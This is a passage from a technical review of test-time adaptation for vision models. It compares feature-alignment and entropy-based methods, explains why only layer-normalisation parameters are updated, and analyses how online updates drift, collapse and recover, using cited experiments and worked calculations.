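Nguyen and colleagues tested PSC on the digit task and on corrupted UTKFace photographs. On digits, $R^2$ was 0.239 for the frozen model, 0.452 for SSA, 0.473 for PSC with $\lambda=0$ and 0.457 for PSC with $\lambda=1$. On faces, $R^2$ averaged 0.583 for SSA, 0.604 for PSC with $\lambda=0$ and 0.619 for PSC with $\lambda=1$, while fine-tuning with labels reached 0.697. PSC improved most over SSA on brightness changes, where $R^2$ rose from 0.423 to 0.554, and on pixelation and snow, where it rose by about 0.08 each.

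Matching the outside directions helped on faces and slightly hurt on digits. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that corruption adds noise in these directions, which the residual loss can suppress, while the shift from house numbers to handwriting needs more freedom. Alternatively, $\tau$ may be very small in a strongly compressed network, and dividing by it would then bring back a form of the dead-feature problem that SSA avoids. Without target labels, a developer cannot choose $\lambda$ by comparing scores and has to guess which kind of shift the model will face.

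The two papers' scores cannot be compared directly because their source models differ. Nguyen and colleagues' frozen digit network scored 0.239 and Adachi and colleagues' scored 0.406, so PSC's score of 0.473 against SSA's 0.511 is not evidence that PSC is the worse method. Whether a method helps at all can also depend on the source model, since BN-adapt raised the weaker digit network's score from 0.239 to 0.341 but lowered the stronger one's from 0.406 to 0.396.

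## Why update only the layer-normalisation parameters?

SSA and PSC update only the affine parameters of a network's normalisation layers, as Tent (Wang et al., 2020) did for BN classifiers. Most of the reasons for this restriction don't depend on the proxy loss, so they also apply to regression.

In Tent's setting the source data is no longer available, so the network's weights are the only remaining record of it, and anything an update erases from them can't be recovered. A deep network is also nonlinear and has millions of weights, which makes it sensitive to steps on a noisy loss computed without labels. The normalisation layers' scales and shifts are safer to change because there are few of them and they act linearly on the features. Networks with normalisation layers already contain these parameters, so a developer doesn't have to add anything or retrain. Feature alignment also stores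 source statistics, which weakens the first reason slightly, but these describe only the network's final features.

When Wang and colleagues updated every weight in their BN classifiers, the result never beat the frozen model. When they updated only the last layer, accuracy could rise at first but fell as the updates continued. They also measured the effects of Tent's two steps, replacing the BN statistics and updating the affine parameters. On small photographs in ten categories (CIFAR-10-C, at the highest severity), the frozen network's error was 40.8%. Replacing the source statistics with target ones cut it to 17.3%, and also updating the affine parameters cut it to 14.3%. The new statistics therefore gave almost nine tenths of the improvement. An LN network has no such statistics, so any improvement has to come from the affine parameters.

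The affine updates seemed to capture the shift rather than the particular images. Wang and colleagues adapted a network on one set of corrupted photographs and tested it on another. When the two sets were the same size, the error was within 0.1 points of the error from adapting directly on the test images.

In one of Wang and colleagues' own experiments, Tent, which updates only the affine parameters, did worse than updating most of the network. The experiment used VisDA-C, where a network trained on rendered 3D models must recognise objects in real photographs. A ResNet-50 with batch normalisation had an error of 56.1% when frozen and 45.6% with Tent, but 39.6% when they updated every layer except the final classifier. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the shift, and say that the best choice of parameters depends on the network, the loss and the tuning. Updating only the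 affine parameters is a cautious default, but it can leave a large shift partly uncorrected.

### Counting the parameters

The vision transformer ViT-B/16 cuts a photograph into patches, turns each patch into a token with 768 features, and passes the tokens through 12 blocks. Each block has two LN layers, and one more follows the last block, which makes 25. Each layer has one scale and one shift per feature:

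$$25\times768\times2=38{,}400.$$

The network has 38,400 layer-normalisation parameters, about 0.045% of its roughly 86 million. *MixTTA* (Jung, Kim and Lee, 2026) gives 36,864, which covers the 12 blocks but not the final normalisation layer's 1,536.

A copy of the original LN parameters takes up about 150 kilobytes, compared with about 350 megabytes for the whole network, so a deployed system can easily keep one and restore it. The reduction in computing time is smaller, because the gradient must still be computed back through nearly the whole network to reach the first LN layer.

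Updating only the few layer-normalisation parameters limits the kind of change that TTA can make, but not its size. For example, setting every scale in a layer to zero would make the layer's output the same for all inputs.

### What scales and shifts can express

In a transformer, the output of an LN layer goes into one or more fixed weight matrices. Let $W$ be such a matrix and $W_k$ its $k$-th column. With the LN output $o_k=\gamma_k\hat x_k+\beta_k$, the matrix produces

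$$Wo=\sum_k\gamma_k\,\hat x_k\,W_k+\sum_k\beta_k\,W_k .$$

Changing $\gamma_k$ has the same effect as multiplying column $k$ of $W$ by a number. Changing the shifts adds the same vector to the output of $W$ for every input. In ViT-B/16, the matrix after the second LN layer of each block has 768 columns of 3,072 weights, so 768 scales control about 2.4 million weights. TTA can use these scales to amplify a feature, mute it or reverse its sign, but not to change the weights within a column relative to one another.

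Adachi and colleagues argue that updating the affine parameters keeps the source knowledge while allowing flexible adaptation. They cite two works on convolutional networks with BN. In *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2021) trained only the BN parameters and left the other weights at random values. Burkholz (2024) argues that BN parameters are sufficient for universal function approximation, meaning that a large enough network could approximate any reasonable function by adjusting them alone. These results concern what the parameters can represent, and they don't settle whether a label-free loss leads to useful parameter values, either for LN or for regression.

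### How BN and LN differ during adaptation

Suppose a BN layer uses the statistics of the target batch, and one feature has the value 6 for one photograph. If the batch's four values are 2, 4, 6 and 8, the mean is 5, the standard deviation is 2.24, and the layer normalises the 6 to 0.45. If they are 6, 8, 10 and 12, the mean is 9 and the same 6 becomes −1.34. The predicted age of the person in the photograph depends on who else is in the batch, although no parameter has changed.

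Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, list three conditions that make these statistics misleading:

- In a small batch, the mean and variance are poor estimates. With a single example, a BN layer that has one value per feature subtracts each value from itself and outputs the same thing for everybody.
- When a batch mixes several kinds of shift, such as noise and fog, one mean and variance must serve all of them and may fit none.
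- When a batch over-represents some correct answers, the statistics lean towards those examples. For age estimation, this could be a school that photographs its pupils one year group at a time.

LN standardises each token using only that token's own features, so the other photographs in the batch don't affect the result. With a learning rate of zero, an LN network would make exactly the same predictions as the frozen model, while a BN network with refreshed statistics would not. Adaptation can therefore change an LN network's predictions only through the gradient steps on $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which depend on the proxy loss.

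### Small, mixed and unbalanced batches in experiments

Niu and colleagues ran Tent on three publicly available classifiers, a ResNet-50 with BN, a ResNet-50 with GN and a ViT-Base with LN, under the three conditions on ImageNet-C. For small batches, they used one image at a time. For mixed shifts, they shuffled all 15 corruptions into one stream of 750,000 images. For unbalanced labels, they sorted the stream by category, so that a batch of 64 contained images from only one or two of the 1,000 categories. The table gives accuracy in per cent at severity 5, the highest, and also at severity 3 for mixed shifts.

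| Condition | BN, frozen | BN, Tent | GN, frozen | GN, Tent | LN, frozen | LN, Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One image at a time | 18.0 | 0.1 | 30.6 | 21.5 | 29.9 | 47.7 |
| Sorted by category | 18.0 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 22.0 | 29.9 | 47.3 |
| Mixed corruptions, severity 5 | 18.0 | 2.3 | 30.6 | 13.4 | 29.9 | 16.5 |
| Mixed corruptions, severity 3 | 39.7 | 41.1 | 54.0 | 33.1 | 53.8 | 70.2 |

As the explanation above predicts, the BN network's accuracy fell to 0.1% when it received one image at a time, which is no better than random guessing among 1,000 categories. In a separate test on Gaussian noise, its accuracy dropped steeply when batches had fewer than eight images. Test-time training, which makes a batch from 20 altered copies of each image, worked on the same BN network with a single image. This is further evidence that the statistics were at fault.

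Batch-independent normalisation alone did not make adaptation safe. Tent made the GN network worse than its frozen version in all four rows. Even on evenly mixed categories with ordinary batches, Tent failed on the GN network under severe Gaussian noise, while it worked well on the BN network. The LN network gained an average of 17 to 18 points on the first two streams, but still failed in some cases. With one image at a time, its accuracy on shot noise fell from 6.7% to 1.0%, because entropy minimisation can make LN networks collapse too.

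The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the normalisation type. The two ResNets have the same design but were trained differently, as their frozen scores show, and the LN network is a transformer, which differs from a ResNet in many other ways. Niu and colleagues chose these pairings because each type of normalisation usually comes with a particular kind of network. The advantage of LN over GN could therefore come from the transformer architecture.

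Jung and colleagues' results for the same kind of network support the narrower claim that LN makes adaptation insensitive to how images are grouped. Tent's accuracy on an LN vision transformer was 51.2% in the ordinary setting, 51.0% with one image at a time and 52.3% with sorted categories. The frozen model scored about 31.6% in all three. With mixed corruptions, Tent's accuracy fell to 16.2%. Corrupted batch statistics can't explain that fall, since LN doesn't use batch statistics. One possible cause is that the same $\gamma$ and $\beta$ have to work for 15 corruptions. Another is that the mixed stream is 15 times as long as a single-corruption stream, which gives errors more time to build up.

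*Adapt in the Wild* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the study with a loss that adds penalties on the features to the entropy, still updating only affine parameters. With one image at a time, the LN network reached 67.4% accuracy, compared with 47.7% for Tent, and the GN network reached 53.8%, compared with 21.5%. On the mixed stream at severity 5, the scores were 61.2% for LN and 43.3% for GN. The methods also used different learning rates, so the loss may not account for the whole difference. But updating only the affine parameters of an LN classifier can more than double its accuracy when the loss is good enough, which suggests that Tent failed on these networks because of its loss and not because it had too few parameters to adjust.

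### An alignment loss brings the batch back

Feature alignment computes a mean and a variance over each batch, so an LN network adapted with SSA depends on the composition of its batches through the updates, but not through the forward pass.

The effect of batch size can be calculated. Take a batch of $n$ examples from the source distribution itself, so that there is nothing to correct. The batch mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ along one direction still differ from the source values, 0 and $\lambda$, by chance. If the features are Gaussian, then on average over many batches $\lambda/\tilde\sigma^2$ is $n/(n-3)$, $\tilde\mu^2/\tilde\sigma^2$ is $1/(n-3)$, and $(\tilde\mu^2+\tilde\sigma^2)/\lambda$ is exactly 1. The average SSA loss for that direction, before weighting, is therefore

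$$\frac12\left[\frac{n+1}{n-3}+1-2\right]=\frac{2}{n-3}.$$

Even when the distribution hasn't shifted, sampling noise gives an expected loss of 0.03 with 64 examples and 0.4 with eight. The second figure is larger than the loss of 0.25 that a real shift in the mean of half a source standard deviation would produce. With a single example, the batch variance is zero and the loss is undefined. An LN network can make predictions for one photograph at a time, but SSA can't adapt it that way without pooling statistics over several photographs.

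Unbalanced batches cause a similar problem. Suppose the source ages have a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 20, and the photographs come from a retirement home where the average age is 80. If the features follow age closely, their mean is 2.25 source standard deviations from the stored mean, which adds about 5 to the loss. Even if every prediction is correct, gradient steps that lower this loss push the predicted ages down towards 35. A BN network with refreshed statistics would make this mistake on the first batch, whereas an LN network that predicts before updating makes it only later, as the updates accumulate.

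These points follow from the formulas. The comparisons of BN, GN and LN all used classifiers with entropy-based losses or test-time training, so they don't show how much of LN's robustness remains with an alignment loss.

### Why restandardising across the batch fails after LN

Copying BN-adapt for LN often fails on transformers, for reasons Yazdanpanah, Bahri and colleagues explain in *Revisiting Layer Normalization for Point Cloud Test Time Adaptation*. Such a method would compute each feature's mean and variance across the batch after LN has standardised each token, then standardise again. The idea is attractive because BN-adapt helped BN networks so much.

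LN gives the $D$ features of every token a mean of exactly 0 and a mean square of exactly 1, so the same is true over all features in the whole batch. Yazdanpanah and colleagues find that as the number of features and the batch size grow, each feature also comes close to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across the batch. Standardising each feature again is then unnecessary, and they report that it often does harm.

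A single feature need not behave this way in every network, since LN fixes only the average over features. If the fourth of four features were always the largest, as in the vector (1, 2, 3, 6), it would come out near 1.60 for every token, so its batch variance would be close to zero. Restandardising would then remove a value that later layers use and magnify noise by dividing by a number close to zero. The operation therefore changes little when a feature fits the approximation, and could erase something the network learned to use when it does not.

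Their alternative, LN-TTA, leaves the standardisation alone and adjusts only the mean and gain of each layer's output, after the scale and shift. If the adjustment multiplies an output by $g$ and adds $m$, the result is

$$g(\gamma\hat x+\beta)+m=(g\gamma)\,\hat x+(g\beta+m),$$

which is the same as replacing the affine parameters with $g\gamma$ and $g\beta+m$. LN-TTA thus makes the same kind of change as Tent, but in a single forward pass without computing gradients. Yazdanpanah and colleagues tested it on transformers that process point clouds, which are objects recorded as sets of points in space. On corrupted versions of three such datasets, it scored 12.35, 15.58 and 3.03 points higher than the frozen model, and it also beat methods that use gradients, including Tent. It processed up to 93 examples a second, on average 39 times as fast as the next-best method without gradients.

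### What scales and shifts cannot repair

LN removes any gain or offset common to all features of a token, even when that information is useful. For example, LN maps (1, 2, 3, 6) and (2, 4, 6, 12) to the same output, and no change to $\gamma$ or $\beta$ can separate them. If the overall size of the final features helped predict the target, an LN layer just before the output would remove that information.

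Jung and colleagues point out that a scale and a shift per feature also cannot mix features, because the scales form a diagonal matrix $\Gamma$. Suppose two features have the values $a$ and $b$ on clean photographs, and a corruption turns the first into $a+0.5b$. Recovering $a$ requires subtracting half of the second feature from the first, but a scale and a shift can only turn the first into $\gamma(a+0.5b)+\beta$.

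The fixed weights after the LN layer can sometimes make up for this. If the next layer computes the sum of the two features, it should output $a+b$ but now outputs $a+1.5b$. Scaling the second feature by 0.5 restores $a+b$. If the layer also computes the difference, $a-b$, that output has become $a-0.5b$, and correcting it takes a scale of 1.5, so no single scale can correct both. A network with one output directly after its last normalisation layer might therefore need no mixing there, but an LN layer inside a transformer feeds thousands of outputs, which may need conflicting scales.

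To see whether real corruptions do this, Jung and colleagues measured how much corrupting an image changes the covariances between features after each LN layer. In a vision transformer, the change grew with the severity of Gaussian noise and was largest in the early layers. Their measure compares whole covariance matrices, including the variances on the diagonal, which scales can correct, so it overestimates the change that scales can't correct.

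Their remedy, MixTTA, adds a small mixing term to the LN output:

$$y=\gamma\odot x+(AB)^\top x+\beta .$$

Here $x$ is the standardised token, $\odot$ multiplies feature by feature, $A$ has 768 rows and $r$ columns, and $B$ has $r$ rows and 768 columns. With $r=4$, the mixing term can combine features along only four directions. $B$ starts at zero, so adaptation begins from the source model. Two further steps keep the mixing term from duplicating the scales and prevent any one direction from dominating it. The researchers added the module to the second LN layer in each of the first five blocks.

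On ImageNet-C at severity 5, the module raised Tent's average accuracy from 51.2% to 55.2% and the accuracy of four stronger entropy-based methods by 0.5 to 1.8 points. But it lowered Tent's accuracy on shot noise from 42.8% to 38.7%, and on Gaussian noise in the stream sorted by category from 46.4% to 37.8%.

The experiments with larger $r$ show why few methods go further. Tent with MixTTA scored 53.7% with $r=1$, 55.2% with $r=4$ and 54.6% with $r=16$. Mixing features helps a little, but replacing the 768 scales of a layer with a full matrix of 589,824 numbers, which can mix features in any way, reduced accuracy to 0.1% for Tent and all four stronger methods, no better than random guessing. This result, from a network with LN, agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding about updating all weights.

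### How many of the layers to update

*Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) adapts the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image into a vector and picks the category whose description has the most similar vector. As corruption grows more severe, the vectors of all images move closer together, even across categories. Mint measures the spread between the categories' average vectors, using the model's own predictions as labels, and updates the LN parameters to increase that spread.

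Bao and colleagues also give one of the few theoretical accounts of why LN scales can be enough. They treat an image's features as four separate groups: those that determine the category, irrelevant ones such as background, a constant displacement caused by the corruption, and random noise. Leaving out the noise for simplicity, the spread between categories is

$$\frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2+d+s^2\|\delta\|^2},$$

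where $\|\mu\|^2$ is the strength of the category features, $d$ is the number of irrelevant ones, $s$ is the severity and $\|\delta\|^2$ is the strength of the displacement. With $\|\mu\|^2=4$ and $d=4$, clean images give 4/8 = 0.5. A corruption with $s^2\|\delta\|^2=8$ cuts this to 4/16 = 0.25. Halving the scales on the displaced features divides their contribution by four, from 8 to 2, and the spread recovers to 4/10 = 0.4. Bao and colleagues prove that one gradient step on their loss lowers the scales on displaced features. It also raises the scales on category features, as long as the predictions depend more on those than on irrelevant features and noise.

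The proof assumes that the corruption has its own separate features. If the corruption mixes features, as in Jung and colleagues' argument, scaling them separately can't undo it. The proof also leaves out LN's mean subtraction and concerns binary classification, so it explains why scales can help a classifier but has little bearing on regression.

Mint raised the average accuracy on corrupted images from 59.0% to 71.0% on CIFAR-10-C, and from 39.6% to 47.0% on ImageNet-C with a larger network. When it processed one image at a time, the scores were still 70.5% and 45.8%. Some of the gain comes from a separate step that moves the category descriptions towards the average image vectors. Mint took 67 seconds to process 10,000 images, compared with 21 seconds for the frozen model, so updating only LN parameters still adds considerable computing time.

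When Bao and colleagues varied which layers to adapt, updating every LN layer in the image encoder worked best. Jung and colleagues found the opposite with two entropy-based methods, DeYO and ReCAP. By default, these methods update 27,648 of the vision transformer's LN parameters, the number in nine of its 12 blocks. Updating the LN parameters in all 12 blocks lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 62.1% for DeYO and from 64.0% to 62.4% for ReCAP.

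The disagreement may come from the different losses or from how the methods use their updates. Mint restores the image encoder after every batch and carries forward only running averages, so a harmful change in a late layer can't accumulate. DeYO and ReCAP keep their updated parameters. Liu and colleagues' gaze network also performed worse when they adjusted the padding in its last layers, so leaving the last layers unchanged may be safer for regression when updates accumulate.

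### The evidence for regression

Nearly all of these results come from classifiers. The direct test of affine updates on an LN regression model is Adachi and colleagues' digit experiment, where SSA raised a vision transformer's $R^2$ from 0.658 to 0.741.

Since $1-R^2$ is proportional to the mean squared error, this is a 24% cut in squared error, or about 13% in RMSE. SSA cut the squared error of the BN ResNet on the same task by 18%. The LN network achieved a similar cut with no statistics to refresh, so affine updates alone can help a regression model. However, changing the network helped more than adapting it, since the frozen transformer scored well above the adapted ResNet's 0.511.

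This evidence is limited to one kind of network and one shift, on a task whose correct answers take only ten values. The handwritten test set also contains roughly equal numbers of each digit, so it avoids the unbalanced batches on which the alignment loss would be least reliable. Adachi and colleagues' tests with continuous answers all used BN networks, so they can't show how an LN network would do on the same tasks.

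## How do batch-by-batch updates drift?

A model that adapts online carries its scales and shifts from one batch to the next, so a bad update affects every prediction that follows. Maharana and colleagues describe the risks of *error accumulation*, where early mistakes compound through later updates, and *catastrophic forgetting*, where the model loses what it learned from the source data.

Drift has three main causes:

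- **Noise.** A batch is a small sample, so its statistics differ from those of the target data by chance.
- **A misplaced minimum.** The proxy loss may be lowest at parameter values where the true error is not.
- **Similar batches.** A camera keeps pointing at the same street, or a clinic sees children in the morning and pensioners in the afternoon. Deviations that would cancel out over a shuffled stream then add up.

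### A one-parameter illustration

The following model is an illustration, not an experiment. It predicts $x+\beta$ for an input $x$, and its only adjustable parameter is the shift $\beta$, which starts at 0. On the source data, $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy loss is half the square of the batch's average prediction, which makes it a very simple kind of feature alignment. Its slope with respect to $\beta$ is the average prediction itself, $\bar x+\beta$. With a learning rate of 0.1, each batch gives

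$$\beta_{t+1}=\beta_t-0.1\,(\bar x_t+\beta_t)=0.9\,\beta_t-0.1\,\bar x_t .$$

Suppose first that nothing has shifted and that each batch contains 16 independent examples. The best value of $\beta$ is 0, but the batch average $\bar x_t$ has variance 1/16, so every step adds 0.01/16 to the variance of $\beta$. Each step also multiplies the existing variance by $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The variance therefore levels off at (0.01/16)/0.19 = 0.0033, a standard deviation of 0.057. $\beta$ keeps fluctuating around 0 but doesn't drift away from it.

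It stays close to 0 only because of the factor 0.9. Without it, the standard deviation would be $0.025\sqrt t$ after $t$ batches, or 0.25 after 100 batches and 2.5 after 10,000. Real networks probably have directions in which little pulls the parameters back. With its default settings, SSA compares 200 batch statistics (100 means and 100 variances), while ViT-B/16 has 38,400 LN parameters. Many combinations of parameter changes may barely affect those statistics on average but alter them slightly in any one batch, and noise could push the model in those directions.

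Suppose 20 batches in a row have a true mean of 2, and then ordinary data return. Ignoring the jitter, $\beta$ reaches −1.76 after the 20 unusual batches. After 20 ordinary batches it is still −0.21, nearly four times the standard deviation of the jitter.

Whether moving $\beta$ to −1.76 was an improvement depends on why the mean rose, which can't be determined from the inputs alone. If a new camera added 2 to every input, the right shift was −2, and adaptation removed 88% of the error. If the higher values were correct, $\beta$ should have stayed at 0, and adaptation left the model 1.76 too low.

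Similarity between neighbouring batches makes $\beta$ vary more, even when no single batch looks unusual. If neighbouring batch averages have a correlation of 0.9 but the same variance as before, the standard deviation of $\beta$ rises from 0.057 to 0.18.

A smaller learning rate reduces these movements but makes them last longer. At a rate of 0.01, the jitter has a standard deviation of 0.018, and the 20 unusual batches move $\beta$ only to −0.36. After 20 ordinary batches, 82% of that displacement remains, compared with 12% at the higher rate.

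### Why variance minimisation collapses

Larger batches reduce noise, but they can't correct a loss whose minimum is in the wrong place. The clearest example is variance minimisation, which makes a network's predictions agree across altered copies of an input. Suppose the prediction is $s f+b$, where $f$ is the output of a fixed network, $s$ a scale and $b$ an offset. If $f$ has variance $v$ over the altered copies, the loss is $s^2v$, which doesn't depend on $b$. Its slope with respect to $s$ is $2sv$, so every step shrinks the scale. With $v=1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, each batch multiplies $s$ by 0.8, and after 20 batches the scale is about 1% of its original value. The loss has fallen at every step, but the predictions now barely vary with the input.

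Adachi and colleagues' digit results match this account. After variance minimisation, the network had an MAE of 75.78 and an RMSE of 75.83. The difference between their squares is the variance of the absolute errors, about 7.6, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.8. The digits themselves have a standard deviation of 2.9. The two would be this close if the network gave nearly the same output for every image, about 76 away from the average digit.

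In the illustration the offset never moves, but in a network the same affine parameters affect both the spread and the level of the predictions. Shrinking the spread can shift the level, and nothing in the loss opposes that. Predictions made during the pass had an MAE of 37.0 and an RMSE of 43.7. An error that grew steadily from 0 to 75.8 would give 37.9 and 43.8, so the output seems to have drifted at a roughly constant rate. This may be because Adachi and colleagues used Adam, which divides each gradient by its recent typical size, so parameters can keep moving at about the same rate even when the gradients are tiny.

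The constant value that the model ends up predicting depends partly on chance. On the six head-angle tests, variance minimisation had $R^2$ values between −0.302 and 0.001, as constant outputs near the average angle would.

### Feature alignment has a misplaced minimum too

SSA's loss does not reward collapse. It contains the source variance divided by the batch variance, so it grows without limit as the features along a direction become constant. But small batches move its minimum. By chance, some batches have a variance that is too low and others one that is too high, and division gives the low ones more influence. For Gaussian features with mean 0, true variance $v$ and source variance $\lambda$, the average loss along one direction over batches of $n$ examples is

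$$\frac12\left[\frac{\lambda}{v}\cdot\frac{n}{n-3}+\frac v\lambda+\frac1{n-3}-2\right].$$

This is smallest at $v=\lambda\sqrt{n/(n-3)}$, not at $v=\lambda$. The minimising variance is 2% too high with 64 examples and 26% too high with eight, or 12% in standard deviation. SSA would therefore move a model slightly away from its source parameters even on data exactly like the source data. The harm from this bias alone is small, since an otherwise perfect model whose predictions spread 12% too widely would still have an $R^2$ of 0.98.

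Batches of similar examples are more dangerous. If a camera films one person, consecutive frames have almost the same features, and the batch variance along some direction might be 1% of the source variance. That direction then adds about 49 to the unweighted loss, compared with 0.03 for a typical shuffled batch of 64. Gradient steps that lower this loss magnify the tiny differences between frames, so the person's predicted age would start to fluctuate.

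### When a step on the proxy loss lowers the true error

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, give a condition for adaptation to help. Write $\psi$ for the proxy loss and $\ell$ for the true loss, both averaged over the current target distribution. A small step along $-\nabla\psi$ changes the true loss by about $-\eta\,\nabla\psi\cdot\nabla\ell$, so it helps when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. The condition is

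$$\nabla\psi\cdot\nabla\ell\;\ge\;\alpha\,\|\nabla\ell\|^2-\zeta,\qquad \alpha>0,\;\zeta\ge0 .$$

The number $\alpha$ measures how strongly the proxy gradient points towards lower true loss, and $\zeta$ allows for a bias in the proxy. Once $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$ falls below $\zeta/\alpha$, the right-hand side of the condition is negative, so the condition permits steps that raise the true loss. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\zeta=0.02$, this happens when the norm of the true gradient is below 0.2. The guarantee is therefore weakest for a model that is already close to its best, because little improvement is possible and the bias remains.

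In the one-parameter illustration with a batch mean of 2, the proxy slope is $\beta+2$. If a camera caused the change, the true slope is also $\beta+2$, and the condition holds with $\alpha=1$ and $\zeta=0$. If the higher values were correct, the true slope is $\beta$. In that case, at $\beta=-0.5$, the proxy slope is 1.5 and the true slope is −0.5, so their product is negative and the next step makes the predictions worse.

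Zhou and colleagues assume this condition only near the source parameters, and assume that adaptation stays in that neighbourhood. Their theorems therefore don't cover a model that has drifted far or collapsed.

They measured the alignment, the dot product divided by $\|\nabla\ell\|^2$, for Tent on image classifiers. This requires true labels, so an operator could not do it after deployment. On ImageNet-C they varied how strongly neighbouring images resembled one another:

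| Resemblance between neighbouring images | Alignment | Change in accuracy with Tent (points) | Corruptions improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (shuffled) | 0.171 | +14.66 | 15 of 15 |
| Weak | 0.157 | +13.65 | 15 of 15 |
| Strong | 0.090 | +3.61 | 12 of 15 |
| Very strong | −0.028 | −12.65 | 0 of 15 |

Tent failed on every corruption once the average alignment turned negative. Zhou and colleagues describe Tent as a BN method, so these were probably BN networks, and skewed batch statistics may account for part of the loss. They also associate stronger alignment with larger gains, which holds within this table but not across datasets. An alignment of 0.066 went with a gain of 23.0 points on CIFAR-10-C, while an alignment of 0.705 went with a gain of 14.1 points on CIFAR-100-C.

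### What a correlated batch is worth

A batch of 64 consecutive video frames contains less information than 64 unrelated photographs. Zhou and colleagues express this as an *effective batch size*, the number of independent examples that would give an equally noisy gradient. They assume that knowing the past changes the probability of any event $i$ steps later by at most $\varrho^i$, where $\varrho$ is between 0 and 1.

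The variance of a batch average is the sum of the variances of its $B$ examples and of the covariances between all pairs, divided by $B^2$. Under the assumption, the covariance between two examples $i$ steps apart is at most $2\sigma^2r^i$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one example's gradient and $r=\sqrt\varrho$. Each pair counts twice in the sum, so the dependence adds at most $4(r+r^2+r^3+\dots)=4r/(1-r)$ per example, in units of $\sigma^2$. The effective batch size is therefore

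$$B_{\text{eff}}=\frac BC,\qquad C=1+\frac{4r}{1-r}.$$

For $\varrho=0.25$, $r$ is 0.5 and $C$ is 5, so a batch of 64 is equivalent to 12.8 independent examples. For $\varrho=0.81$, $C$ is 37 and the same batch is equivalent to fewer than two. These are worst cases because the formula uses the largest covariance the assumption allows, so a real batch may be equivalent to more independent examples.

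As a rough guide, aligning features using 12.8 examples instead of 64 would raise SSA's expected loss on unshifted data from 0.03 to 0.2 per direction.

The effective batch size accounts for similarity within a batch, but not for all the effects of similarity between batches. In their analysis of a simple gradient method, Zhou and colleagues assume that each batch's gradient is correct on average, given everything that came before. This assumption fails when a school photographs one year group at a time, because the skew of each batch can then be predicted from the previous one. In the one-parameter illustration, a run of skewed batches did more damage than noise because the deviations all had the same sign.

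### How long recovery takes after a shift

Zhou and colleagues define *recovery complexity* as the number of batches after a shift until the model's excess loss stays below a tolerance $\epsilon$, except with some small probability $\delta$ at each later batch. When the proxy has no bias ($\zeta=0$), they prove that no method that sees only noisy proxy gradients can guarantee recovery in fewer batches than a constant times

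$$\frac{C}{B\,\alpha^2\,\epsilon}.$$

Ordinary gradient steps increase the recovery time by only a logarithmic factor, provided that the bias is small. Halving the alignment quadruples the recovery time, and a dependence factor $C$ of 5 multiplies it by five. Recovery time grows only logarithmically with the size of the shift, because each step reduces the excess loss by a constant proportion.

The researchers checked these relationships in a simulation with one parameter and a squared-error loss, similar to the illustration above. The correct parameter value jumped from 0 to 3, and they averaged the number of batches until recovery over 100 runs.

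| Alignment α (batches of 16) | Batches to recover | Batch size (α = 0.2) | Batches to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 322 | 1 | 323.5 |
| 0.10 | 77 | 4 | 82 |
| 0.20 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| 0.50 | 4 | 64 | 6 |

Recovery takes fewer batches when the batches are larger, but not fewer examples, since it took about 300 to 390 examples at every batch size. The simulation builds in the theory's assumptions, so it confirms the algebra but not that the theory fits real networks.

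Recovery is measured here by the excess loss relative to the nearby parameters that minimise the proxy loss, not those that minimise the true loss. In the illustration where the higher values were correct, a model that settles at $\beta=-2$ therefore counts as fully recovered, although all its predictions are 2 too low. The upper bound excludes such cases by requiring a small $\zeta$.

Over a stream of $T$ batches with $K$ shifts and a recovery time of $\tau$, the share of batches outside the tolerance is at most about $\delta+(K+1)\tau/T$. With $\tau=77$, $\delta=0.05$ and 10,000 batches, the bound is 20% for 19 shifts and 82% for 99. The bound is so high for 99 shifts because the model can spend most of the stream recovering.

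### SSA with small batches and large steps

Adachi and colleagues varied SSA's batch size and learning rate on their three image tasks. The BN networks again adapted before making the scored predictions. The table gives the average $R^2$ for each task.

| Setting | Digits | Age | Head angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 0.406 | −0.678 | 0.706 |
| Default (batch of 64, learning rate 0.001) | 0.509 | 0.722 | 0.777 |
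| Batch of 8 | 0.353 | 0.668 | 0.718 |
| Batch of 16 | 0.497 | 0.690 | 0.754 |
| Batch of 256 | 0.522 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| Learning rate 0.0001 | 0.472 | 0.703 | 0.753 |
| Learning rate 0.005 | 0.510 | 0.706 | 0.772 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 0.212 | 0.658 | 0.756 |

On digits, a batch of eight or a learning rate of 0.01 left the adapted network worse than the frozen one. At the higher learning rate, the three runs had a spread of 0.21 around an average of 0.212, compared with a spread of 0.03 at the default rate. Adachi and colleagues attribute the effect of batch size to the accuracy of the estimated mean and variance, and consider batches of 16 or more competitive.

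With a batch of eight, the mean head-angle score was still above the frozen model's, but four of the six individual tests scored below it. The age network could tolerate the most error, because its frozen score was so poor that every setting in the table was a large improvement.

These experiments don't isolate noise in the loss, because batch size also affects the number of updates and the normalisation statistics. For the same number of images, a batch of eight gives eight times as many updates as a batch of 64, and a BN network computes noisier statistics from it. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (Guha Majumdar and Saha, 2026) reports a similar trade-off for a BN classifier on CIFAR-10-C. Refreshing the BN statistics alone worked better with larger batches, but Tent's average accuracy rose from 83.8% with batches of 32 images to 85.1% with 128, then fell to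 84.8% with 512. Guha Majumdar and Saha suggest that larger batches give Tent better statistics but fewer updates.

### How classifiers collapse

Entropy minimisation also has a minimum in the wrong place, because a classifier that gives every image the same category with complete confidence has zero entropy. Niu and colleagues tracked a ResNet-50 with GN as Tent adapted it to ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, the network adapted well and its gradients stayed stable in size. At severity 5, the gradients grew sharply and then shrank to almost zero as the network came to predict one category for every image.

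A collapsed classifier stays collapsed because its loss has almost no gradient, so even clean later batches cannot restore it. In the one-parameter illustration, by contrast, the loss has a gradient wherever $\beta$ is wrong, so ordinary data bring $\beta$ back towards 0.

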